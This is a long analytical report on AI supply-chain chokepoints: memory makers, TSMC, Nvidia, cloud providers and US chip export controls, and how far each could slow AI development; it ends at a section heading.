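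The memory beside the processor now costs more than all the other components of an AI chip combined. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on components for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and processors stayed at about 13–14%. The shortage has made memory makers very profitable. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei admitted to being jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%.

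SK Hynix leads in high-bandwidth memory with about 57% of the market. Akimitsu's concentration index of 4,174 implies that, of Samsung and Micron, one has 22% and the other 21%. If SK Hynix stopped production and the other two raised their output by a fifth, they would replace 15% of its supply, and world supply would fall by 48%. If the smallest of the three stopped instead and the other two raised their output by a fifth, world supply would fall by only 5%.

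The figure of one-fifth is invented, and it may be too high for the first year. Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to stacked memory, but 蘇 reports a shortage of every type, so they have little to spare. SK Hynix is therefore the only one of the three that could slow AI much on its own. To do so, it would have to give up an extraordinarily profitable business while Samsung and Micron charged even higher prices.

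### How soon Samsung and Intel could take over

Wei told analysts in July that changing foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new foundry's process, adapt its design, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. Wei has an interest in making the switch sound slow. But Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and wants TSMC's rivals to succeed, agrees in *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) that getting a chip working on a new process takes years. He considers Intel "at least in the ballpark" of TSMC's technology.

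Some customers could move to Samsung faster because they have already worked with it. Samsung made Nvidia's gaming chips in 2020, and Tesla has hired it to make AI processors. Production volume is another obstacle. Samsung's foundry had revenue of $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a twelfth of TSMC's.

But keeping AI supplied would not require replacing all of TSMC's output. AI processors used only about a ninth of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so if Samsung and Intel together had a tenth of leading-edge capacity and gave all of it to AI, they could in principle have made most of those processors. The chips would have been slower, more would have been defective, and Intel would have had none of its best capacity left for its own products. Even so, TSMC looks more replaceable over five years than its 90% share suggests, though over one year it is close to irreplaceable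 because the designs would not be ready.

Packaging work is likely to move to other companies sooner. Intel already packages chips for Amazon, and analysts on the July call asked Wei about the growing interest in EMIB-T, an Intel method that connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. TrendForce describes similar methods at two Taiwanese packaging companies, ASE and SPIL. Wei said he welcomed the competition and that TSMC's packaging lines were "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Packaging by Intel may therefore allow TSMC to fabricate more processors.

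New entrants may not weaken TSMC either. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that by October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and that Wei's condition was that TSMC run the factory.

### Refusing, rationing and not building

TSMC could restrict AI chips by refusing a customer, by rationing capacity among customers, or by declining to build new factories.

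While every production line is full, refusing one customer does little to reduce the total supply of AI chips. If TSMC turned Nvidia away, AMD and Google would take the wafers, and the world's data centres would mainly end up with different chips. Nvidia would suffer greatly, but AI as a whole would be delayed only until other designers could use the freed capacity. To reduce the total supply, TSMC would have to turn away every company that designs AI accelerators.

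TSMC already rations its wafers routinely. Wei told analysts that the company works with customers to balance wafers between different kinds of processor. He also discounts their requests. He said every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because they are all very aggressive, as he thinks chief executives have to be. TSMC checks the progress of data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) quotes supply-chain sources who say the company has grown more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it.

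TSMC could use the same system to hold AI back on purpose. At the 2025 level of use, halving the wafers for AI processors would have freed only 5% or 6% of leading-edge capacity for phones, laptops and other products. TSMC would have trouble selling even that at a good price today, since Wei reports weak demand for consumer goods. The loss of income would also be far out of proportion to the number of wafers moved, and shareholders would see it in the next set of results. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter.

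Declining to build new factories is the hardest method to detect and the slowest to take effect. A factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC could approve fewer this year without causing a shortfall until about 2028. If it then had a tenth less capacity than it otherwise would have, rivals with the remaining 10% of the market would have to raise their output by 90% to fill the gap.

### Thompson's brake

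Thompson argues that TSMC has already slowed AI in this way without meaning to. It raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, then kept it roughly flat. Spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and cloud companies had begun to spend heavily. Because factories take years to build, those flat budgets led to the shortage of 2025 and 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors in late 2025 that they could have used more computing capacity than they had. Wei said cloud companies had told him to worry about chips, not electricity.

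The caution was rational for TSMC. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its buildings and machines, which it has to pay for whether or not orders arrive. In January Wei said that he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 and that a careless decision would be a disaster. But if TSMC builds too little, its customers lose sales they could have made with more chips. Thompson concludes that TSMC has passed its risk on to them and that pleading with it will not help. In his view, only a serious competitor would make TSMC build more, so the customers should pay to turn Samsung or Intel into one.

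The historical part of this argument is weaker because only a small share of leading-edge wafers went to AI, and AI chip designers could have obtained more by outbidding phone makers. Packaging and memory were tighter limits in those years, and TSMC controls only the packaging. The slump in phone and computer sales in 2023 also gave TSMC a reason for caution unrelated to AI. But Epoch AI expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, so Thompson's account may fit 2027 better than 2024.

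TSMC has also changed course since January. By April, Thompson was writing that its tone had moved from sceptical to convinced, according to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026). TSMC raised its 2026 budget in July, and the budget is now about 50% more than it spent in 2025. It usually works on four or five new factories at a time but now has about 20 under way, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, and some expect $90 billion. Wei told investors in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

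Even so, most of the increase in TSMC's spending on expansion has only kept pace with sales. At the midpoint of its forecasts, TSMC will spend about 35% of its 2026 revenue on expansion, compared with about 34% in 2025. It had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it could afford to spend more, though ASML might not be able to supply the machines. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders.

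Nobody outside TSMC knows how large the gap between demand and supply is. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for its most advanced wafers was 30–50% above supply, and Wei would say only that the gap was very big. If the analyst's range held for AI chips, whose output has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, closing the gap at once would raise output to the level it would otherwise reach in roughly three to five months. Part of the gap comes from TSMC's prices, because some of the unmet demand would disappear if they were higher. Wei says he won't raise them four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it.

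### Whether a commercial limit is a choice about AI

TSMC could have built more capacity in 2023, and no rival made up the shortfall. If Thompson is even partly right, one company's investment plan limited how much AI the world could run for several years. That counts against the claim that no single actor makes a difference, whether or not TSMC's managers meant to slow AI.

The delay is much weaker evidence that anyone could slow AI deliberately. Wei describes asking whether his customers' demand is real, not whether the world would be better off with less AI. A limit based on a sales forecast goes away when the forecast improves, as this one began to within months. People who worry about AI can be glad of the delay, but they can't count on TSMC to cause another when it matters most.

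A chief executive who wanted to slow AI could still, up to a point, use the forecast to justify a smaller budget. Investors cannot prove that a $50 billion budget reflects a moral view rather than caution, but they can question it. In July, analysts mostly asked Wei about his budget for the next three years, whether rivals would take ASML's machines if he didn't, and how long customers would have to wait. This scrutiny leaves TSMC less freedom to be cautious than it had when fewer people cared how many factories it built.

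### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

TSMC has cut off a major customer once, the Chinese company Huawei, and the case shows fairly clearly whose decision it was. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. TSMC reviewed its chips, found they contained too little American technology to fall under the rule, and kept selling. Huawei was its second-largest customer after Apple and accounted for about 14% of its revenue that year.

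In May 2020 the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools or software. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and stopped shipping to it by 14 September, when the grace period ended. Huawei's importance to TSMC had hardly changed, but the new rule forced TSMC to stop supplying a customer it had chosen to serve.

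TSMC could not realistically have defied the order, because its factories depend on American equipment and American companies were already its main customers. Its dependence on those customers has since grown, and North American customers provided 79% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Cutting off Huawei cost TSMC little, and TSMC's revenue in dollars grew by about 31% in 2020. Apple, AMD and other customers took the capacity, so the number of advanced chips in the world barely changed. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021.

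Huawei needed about three years to find a partial substitute. In 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC reportedly made with the older DUV machines Lin describes. Some TSMC silicon also reached Huawei despite the ban. Investigators found it in 2024 when they took apart one of Huawei's AI processors, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the part. A foundry knows who placed an order but not always who will end up with the chip, so even an outright refusal to supply a company depends on how well the foundry checks its other customers.

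### Taipei's hold on the company

Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987. The government's National Development Fund has since reduced its holding to about 6%, which gives it a board seat but far too few votes to direct the company. Foreign investors own most of the shares.

The government has more power through the law. It licenses exports of sensitive technology and must approve large investments abroad, a power it has used to ensure that the newest manufacturing processes are used in Taiwan first. It has tried to use chip exports as political leverage at least once. In September 2025 it announced limits on exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office in Pretoria, then suspended them within days. An order to stop making AI chips would be legally conceivable, but it would mainly hurt the United States, which Taiwan relies on for weapons and, it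 hopes, for protection.

Many Taiwanese call the factories a "silicon shield". The idea is that China will hesitate to attack Taiwan because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend the island because it depends on them too. A Taiwanese government that believed this would be very reluctant to withhold the chips Americans most want.

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that the factories thought to shield Taiwan could become a target. If only the United States had AI that gave it an overwhelming military advantage, China's best move might be to destroy the factories with missiles, without invading. Thompson therefore wants China to depend on TSMC too, and would let Chinese companies buy from it. Nobody can test his assumption that Chinese leaders would start a war over chips rather than live with American superiority. But his argument gives Taiwan a reason to care about how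 AI develops as well as how many chips it sells.

TSMC's expansion in the United States may slowly reduce Taiwan's ability to withhold chips. In July the company raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. But it is building 13 advanced factories in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere, so Taiwan will remain the centre of production for some time.

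### Nvidia's place in the queue

Nvidia owns none of these factories, but it supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to an analyst estimate that Akimitsu cites. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which cloud companies receive them and when, so a company that fell out of favour could wait months longer than its competitors. Sacra's *CoreWeave Leverages Nvidia Manufacturing Edge* describes how CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia has invested, built its business on getting Nvidia's chips ready to rent out faster than larger rivals could.

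That power comes largely from Nvidia's early orders. It reportedly booked CoWoS packaging for 800,000 to 850,000 wafers in 2026, more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Broadcom, which helps Google and others turn their designs into chips, booked the next-largest share, followed by AMD.

Nvidia could use its allocation to decide who builds AI, but it would struggle to reduce the total amount built. If it cancelled half its orders, TSMC would offer the packaging lines to Broadcom and AMD. Those companies would need time to order enough memory and processors, and many programmers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, so the industry would lose some computing power for about a year. Nvidia could slow AI more by keeping its bookings and storing the finished chips. TSMC's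 inspectors look for such stockpiles, though their aim is to avoid a collapse in later orders.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators partly to avoid waiting for Nvidia's. Sacra notes that they still need TSMC to make and package these chips, and Wccftech reported early in 2026 that Microsoft, Google and Meta could not get guaranteed delivery times for theirs. Each such design makes Nvidia easier to replace but does not reduce the need for TSMC. Only a design that Samsung or Intel could both make and package would reduce dependence on both Nvidia and TSMC, and customers would have to start work on it years before they needed it.

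## Cloud providers: what they can switch off, and who would take their place

Once an accelerator is running in a data centre, TSMC and Nvidia have little control over who uses it. The data centre's owner decides who does, and can usually cut off a customer within minutes. The largest cloud providers rent out computing power and also sell access to finished models through catalogues such as Amazon's Bedrock, so a bank that already keeps its records with Amazon can add Claude to its software through the same account. Their budgets also largely determine how many accelerators will be running in a year or two.

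Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the cloud providers' own forecasts of their capital spending.

| Company | Cloud share, Q3 2025 | Cloud share, Q3 2026 | Capital spending forecast for 2026 |
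|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $170 billion |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | – | – | $135–145 billion |

Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba follow with 4% each. Meta builds mainly for itself, so it has no share of the cloud market, but it is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, has a much smaller share of its market than ASML or TSMC has of theirs.

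### Suspending an account

A provider's fastest option is to lock a customer out. Amazon did this in January 2021 to Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the following night because the network was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline by the early hours of 11 January.

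Parler sued the same day. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach before Amazon could terminate. Amazon answered that it had only suspended the account, which the contract allowed it to do immediately. On 21 January a federal judge in Seattle declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned on 15 February with a small hosting company, SkySilk, after five weeks offline.

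Web servers were plentiful in 2021, but Parler struggled to find a host because larger companies didn't want it either, and Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores. The site came back once one small company was willing to host it. The delay therefore had more to do with how many companies shared Amazon's view of Parler than with Amazon's share of the market.

A frontier developer would have a harder time than Parler finding a replacement host like SkySilk, because it needs many thousands of linked accelerators. It would also have a stronger contract than Parler's, since large customers negotiate their own terms and commit to years of payments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has promised cloud companies billions of dollars while its own customers can leave at any time. A provider that locked out such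 a customer without good cause would risk losing that income and could expect a claim for damages.

### Forbidding a use

A provider can also keep a customer but forbid some uses of its services. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. After reviewing its own business records, Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

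Unit 8200 had probably moved most of the data by then. According to the Guardian, it transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance but may have done little to limit it.

A leading AI model takes up far less space than those recordings, so moving the files would hardly delay its developer. Finding accelerators would take longer, as would adapting the software if the model had been running on Google's or Amazon's own chips and the new host offered only Nvidia's.

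Providers could use their terms of service to slow AI, for example by refusing to host training runs above a certain size until an outside body had tested the developer's previous model. Their ability to enforce such a rule depends on what they can see. Heim, Fist and colleagues judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can probably distinguish a very large training run from large-scale inference, and can estimate how much computing it uses, from data they already collect for billing and maintenance. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what a model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Providers therefore seem able to enforce a limit on size but not a ban on dangerous research. The size limit has also become harder to enforce since 2024, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and may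 look like ordinary use from outside.

### Refusing to host a model

How easily a provider could drop one model depends on how the model is hosted. If the provider sells the model through its own catalogue, it can remove the listing. Customers could then go to another cloud or directly to the developer, though many would need a new contract and some days or weeks of reprogramming. If the developer runs the model on rented machines, the provider sees only a customer's workload. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to cut off the whole account, but impossible for now to cut off one model unless the provider can inspect the customer's code or data.

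A developer can withdraw its own model everywhere. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Irish Times had reported the withdrawal by 13 June in *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Anthropic is a developer and acted on a government order, so the case is not evidence that a cloud company would withdraw a model on its own. Users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a rival's.

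### Anthropic's landlord

A provider that wants to stop serving a developer can also wait until their contract allows it. Anthropic rents a data centre, Colossus 1, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI, a rival to Anthropic, in February 2026. After the purchase, SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, because of connection delays and mismatched chips, and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The agreement runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

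Anthropic has since rented more capacity from SpaceX. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that by October they had two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give notice on the first before January 2027 or on the second before March, so the earliest Anthropic could lose the machines is early April under the first agreement and the end of May under the second. The payments could total $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

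The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if computing power grows scarcer, SpaceX could use the exit clause to cancel and then offer Anthropic the same machines at two or three times the price. Anthropic, he said, would have almost no choice but to pay. He expects scarcity partly because newly elected Democratic governors may slow the building of data centres. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports Musk's reply that the clause could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if computing power became plentiful and cheap.

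SpaceX would give up a great deal by cutting Anthropic off permanently. It now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk has publicly attacked Anthropic's chatbot, but SpaceX still rents to the company. The deal also shows how quickly a new supplier can appear. SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, with 3% of the market, because it owned chips that others could put to better use.

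### Thirty per cent of a full market

If a provider with 30% of the market closed its data centres, the effect would be s(1 − r), the formula introduced earlier, with s = 0.3. The replacement fraction depends on how much unused capacity its rivals have. If they can raise their output by a fraction g, they add 0.7g, and total supply falls by:

0.3 − 0.7g

| Rivals' spare capacity (g) | Replacement fraction (r) | Fall in total supply |
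|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93% | 2% |
| 20% | 47% | 16% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| None | 0% | 30% |

If a cloud provider with nearly a third of the world's computing supply closed, the closure would hardly matter once its customers had moved to other providers, as long as those providers had plenty of idle machines. But if every data centre were full, the world would lose nearly a third of its supply. Nobody can replace ASML because no other company knows how to build its machines. Many companies can run a data centre, but a company that has already rented out all its accelerators can't offer them to anyone else.

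The market in late 2026 is near the bottom of the table. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 either (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that by November Amazon had sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027 and part of 2028. Amazon still reserves some machines for customers who rent by the hour, but some of those customers complain that they can't get any. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes shortages at all three of the largest providers. Even Google, which designs its own accelerators, pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

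A shortage of spare computing capacity gives a small provider much less power to slow AI. CoreWeave has about 2% of the market, so the other providers could replace it completely if roughly 2% of their capacity were spare.

The effect of closing a provider also fades, though not completely. If the remaining 70% of the world's compute kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it would pass the old total in about four and a half months. The world would still have less compute than it would have had without the closure, until someone else bought the chips the closed provider had planned to buy.

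All of this assumes that the provider leaves its accelerators idle. If Amazon instead just ended its contract with Anthropic, Anthropic might spend a year looking for replacements, but Amazon could rent the machines to the next company in the queue, and the world's supply of computing would barely change. Scarcity therefore gives a cloud provider great power over any one customer, but the provider can substantially reduce the total supply only by keeping machines switched off that others want to rent. A complete shutdown would cost Amazon half a billion dollars a day in sales, based on the $46 billion its cloud business took in during the third quarter.

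Evicting a frontier AI developer could still slow frontier development if the next company in line used the machines for something else, such as recommending videos. If that company were another frontier developer, the eviction would mostly change which developer was ahead.

### Cutting investment

Spending less on new data centres is the slowest way for a hyperscaler to reduce the supply of computing. The company could still meet its commitments to existing customers and would need only its shareholders' permission. The effect would take a year or more to appear, because chips already on order would keep arriving and builders would finish the sites they had started.

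Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, and forecast $720 billion to $740 billion for all of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the 2026 total, so if it halved its budget and the others kept theirs the same, the four companies' spending would fall by about 15%.

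The chip shortage makes it hard for Amazon's cloud customers to find another provider, but it also means that other companies would buy whatever chips Amazon declined. TSMC and the memory makers already have more orders than they can fill. The main difficulty for Amazon's rivals would be finding buildings with enough electricity. Microsoft lowered its own 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because capacity it had ordered from other companies was late. If rivals could house two-thirds of the chips that Amazon gave up, the 15% cut would shrink to 5%.

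If all four companies cut back at once, the loss would be much harder to offset, since few other buyers could afford so many chips. An agreement among them to build less could break antitrust law, but they might all cut back for the same reason without agreeing to. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70% from the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Jassy told investors that Amazon could pay for its plans. If investors stopped believing such assurances, AI would slow down without anyone deciding to slow it, as it did when TSMC was cautious.

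Existing commitments limit how fast a company could change course. By the end of September, Google had promised to buy $924 billion worth of equipment, capacity and other supplies, and owed another $152 billion, mostly for leases that had not yet begun. Budgets are an imperfect guide to computing power. Amazon raised its spending forecast by $20 billion in July mainly because memory and other components had become more expensive.

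### Providers as the regulator's intermediaries

A government could use the cloud companies' position instead of leaving each of them to decide when to act. Heim and colleagues propose this in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare cloud providers to banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records and stop suspicious payments. Providers would have four roles:

- **Securer:** protect models and data from theft. The paper considers present security good enough against opportunists but not against determined, well-funded attackers.
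- **Record keeper:** store information about who rents large amounts of computing power and how much they use.
- **Verifier:** check customers' identities and claims, for instance that a developer trained several small models and not one large one.
- **Enforcer:** slow, limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

If the law required developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, a cloud provider would ask for proof of notification before supplying the machines. It would then compare the developer's description of the run with the computing the developer used. If they didn't match, the provider would alert the regulator and might pause the work. The rules would apply only to customers who use enormous amounts of computing, so nearly all would notice nothing.

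This would be more precise than chip export controls. A government can't easily recall a chip that has gone abroad, but a provider can end a rental or restore it the next day. Developers could try to evade the rules by dividing a training run among several providers, so the providers would have to report in a common format. Developers could also move to a country with laxer rules, which is why Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs international support. They present it as a concept for debate and leave much of the law to be worked out.

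President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not made them final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers' identities and be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the narrower law he signed a year later left out these requirements.

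The idea remains in other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues include identity checks on buyers of computing power in their "pause button". A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet.

### Landlords with models of their own

Some cloud providers compete with the customers they check, which banks seldom do. Google, for example, trains Gemini in its own data centres. Cloud providers also invest in AI companies. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, to be paid in stages, and Google was also a large shareholder. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. These companies profit from AI's growth both by renting out computing power and through their investments, so they have little reason to hold it back.

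This objection is a strong reason to doubt that a hyperscaler will slow AI voluntarily. If Amazon cut Anthropic's computing power, it would reduce its own cloud revenue and the value of its stake in Anthropic. A provider would be more tempted to cut a competitor's computing power, but that would shift business to the provider's own models without reducing the amount of AI. Past voluntary action fits this pattern, since Amazon acted against Parler and Microsoft against Unit 8200 after public scandals, and neither customer was important to the provider's income.

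A legal duty would be less vulnerable, because a company can have a poor motive and still obey the law. But the provider would learn when its competitors were starting large training runs, and could be slow to approve them. Heim and colleagues would limit what providers collect and share, and have regulators investigate violations. They would also apply the rules to companies that use their own data centres, so that Google could not avoid them by calling its training runs internal. Google would then be checking itself, so a regulator would need its own inspectors to verify the reports.

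Without such inspectors, restrictions on cloud customers would mainly affect developers that rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to satisfy their cloud providers before a large training run, while Google and Meta could start one in their own data centers without asking anyone.

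## The United States government: export controls and powers at home

Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American companies, and about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. A single federal law could therefore reach most of the world's frontier development, including training runs in Google's and Meta's own data centres. But Washington has mainly used its power over AI to decide which chips may leave the country.

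### Who decides on a chip licence

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade with other countries. Congress has handed much of its power over exports to the president, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. It was the fourth such law since 1949 (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies to the bureau, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, the dispute can go up through a series of committees to the president. The bureau sets a review policy for each type of product. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case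 review", they start without a presumption either way. Moving a chip from the first policy to the second can open a market even though the chip remains controlled.

The bureau can act fast because the 2018 law exempts its rules from the public consultation most federal agencies must hold and from most court challenges. It can also tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence. Congress can overrule the bureau only by passing a law, and it needs two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto. An administration can therefore change nearly everything about chip exports on its own, and its successor can reverse those changes.

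### AI chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The executive branch took every step in this table without a new law:

| Date | Step | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned, and cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI diffusion rule extends licensing to the whole world | Tighter |
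| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Looser |
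| May 2026 | Commerce says exporters still need licences to supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Commerce issues a rule to close a loophole for AI chips | Tighter |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed of its best chips, slowed their connections and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 revision dropped the connection test, so it covered both. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than an H100 but reads its memory faster. This makes it poor for training but good for inference, so the revised rule held back the development of AI in China more than its deployment.

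President Biden's AI diffusion rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, went much further. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that buyers who met security conditions would still have had access to large clusters of chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce it and promised a replacement.

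The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later. On 8 December it went further, approving H200 sales in return for a 25% payment to the government, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money as an import tariff. The chips must enter the United States for laboratory tests, and the importer pays the 25% then. Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether this is legal.

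David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the sales, arguing that America has more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips and that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January.

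The January rule caps each chip's sales to China at half its American sales. According to Khawam, China could still buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Exporters must certify that their customers screen users to keep out the Chinese military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubt that anyone could verify this, because a buyer can move the chips once they are in China.

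China probably received far fewer H200s than the rule allowed. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders, and American licensing terms delayed shipments. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal, though it still took in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from selling weaker chips in China.

### Gaps after the diffusion rule

Dropping the diffusion rule weakened two other controls. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. The diffusion rule covered every country, and once the administration stopped enforcing it, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau told them that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered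 Entities* (2026). A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules in place since 2023. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

The other gap involves foundries. After Huawei obtained TSMC chips through an intermediary, the Biden administration told foundries to assume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they have carried out certain checks. That presumption relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter to the bureau that, without the requirement, a foundry might again make advanced chips for an unvetted customer in a third country. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*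 (2026), which quotes the letter, the Trump administration had still not issued its promised replacement for the rule more than a year later. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, but the 2018 law gives her the right to demand the bureau's licensing records.

In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close an AI chip loophole. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that month's controversy over Nvidia and China.

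### The chip bills in December 2026

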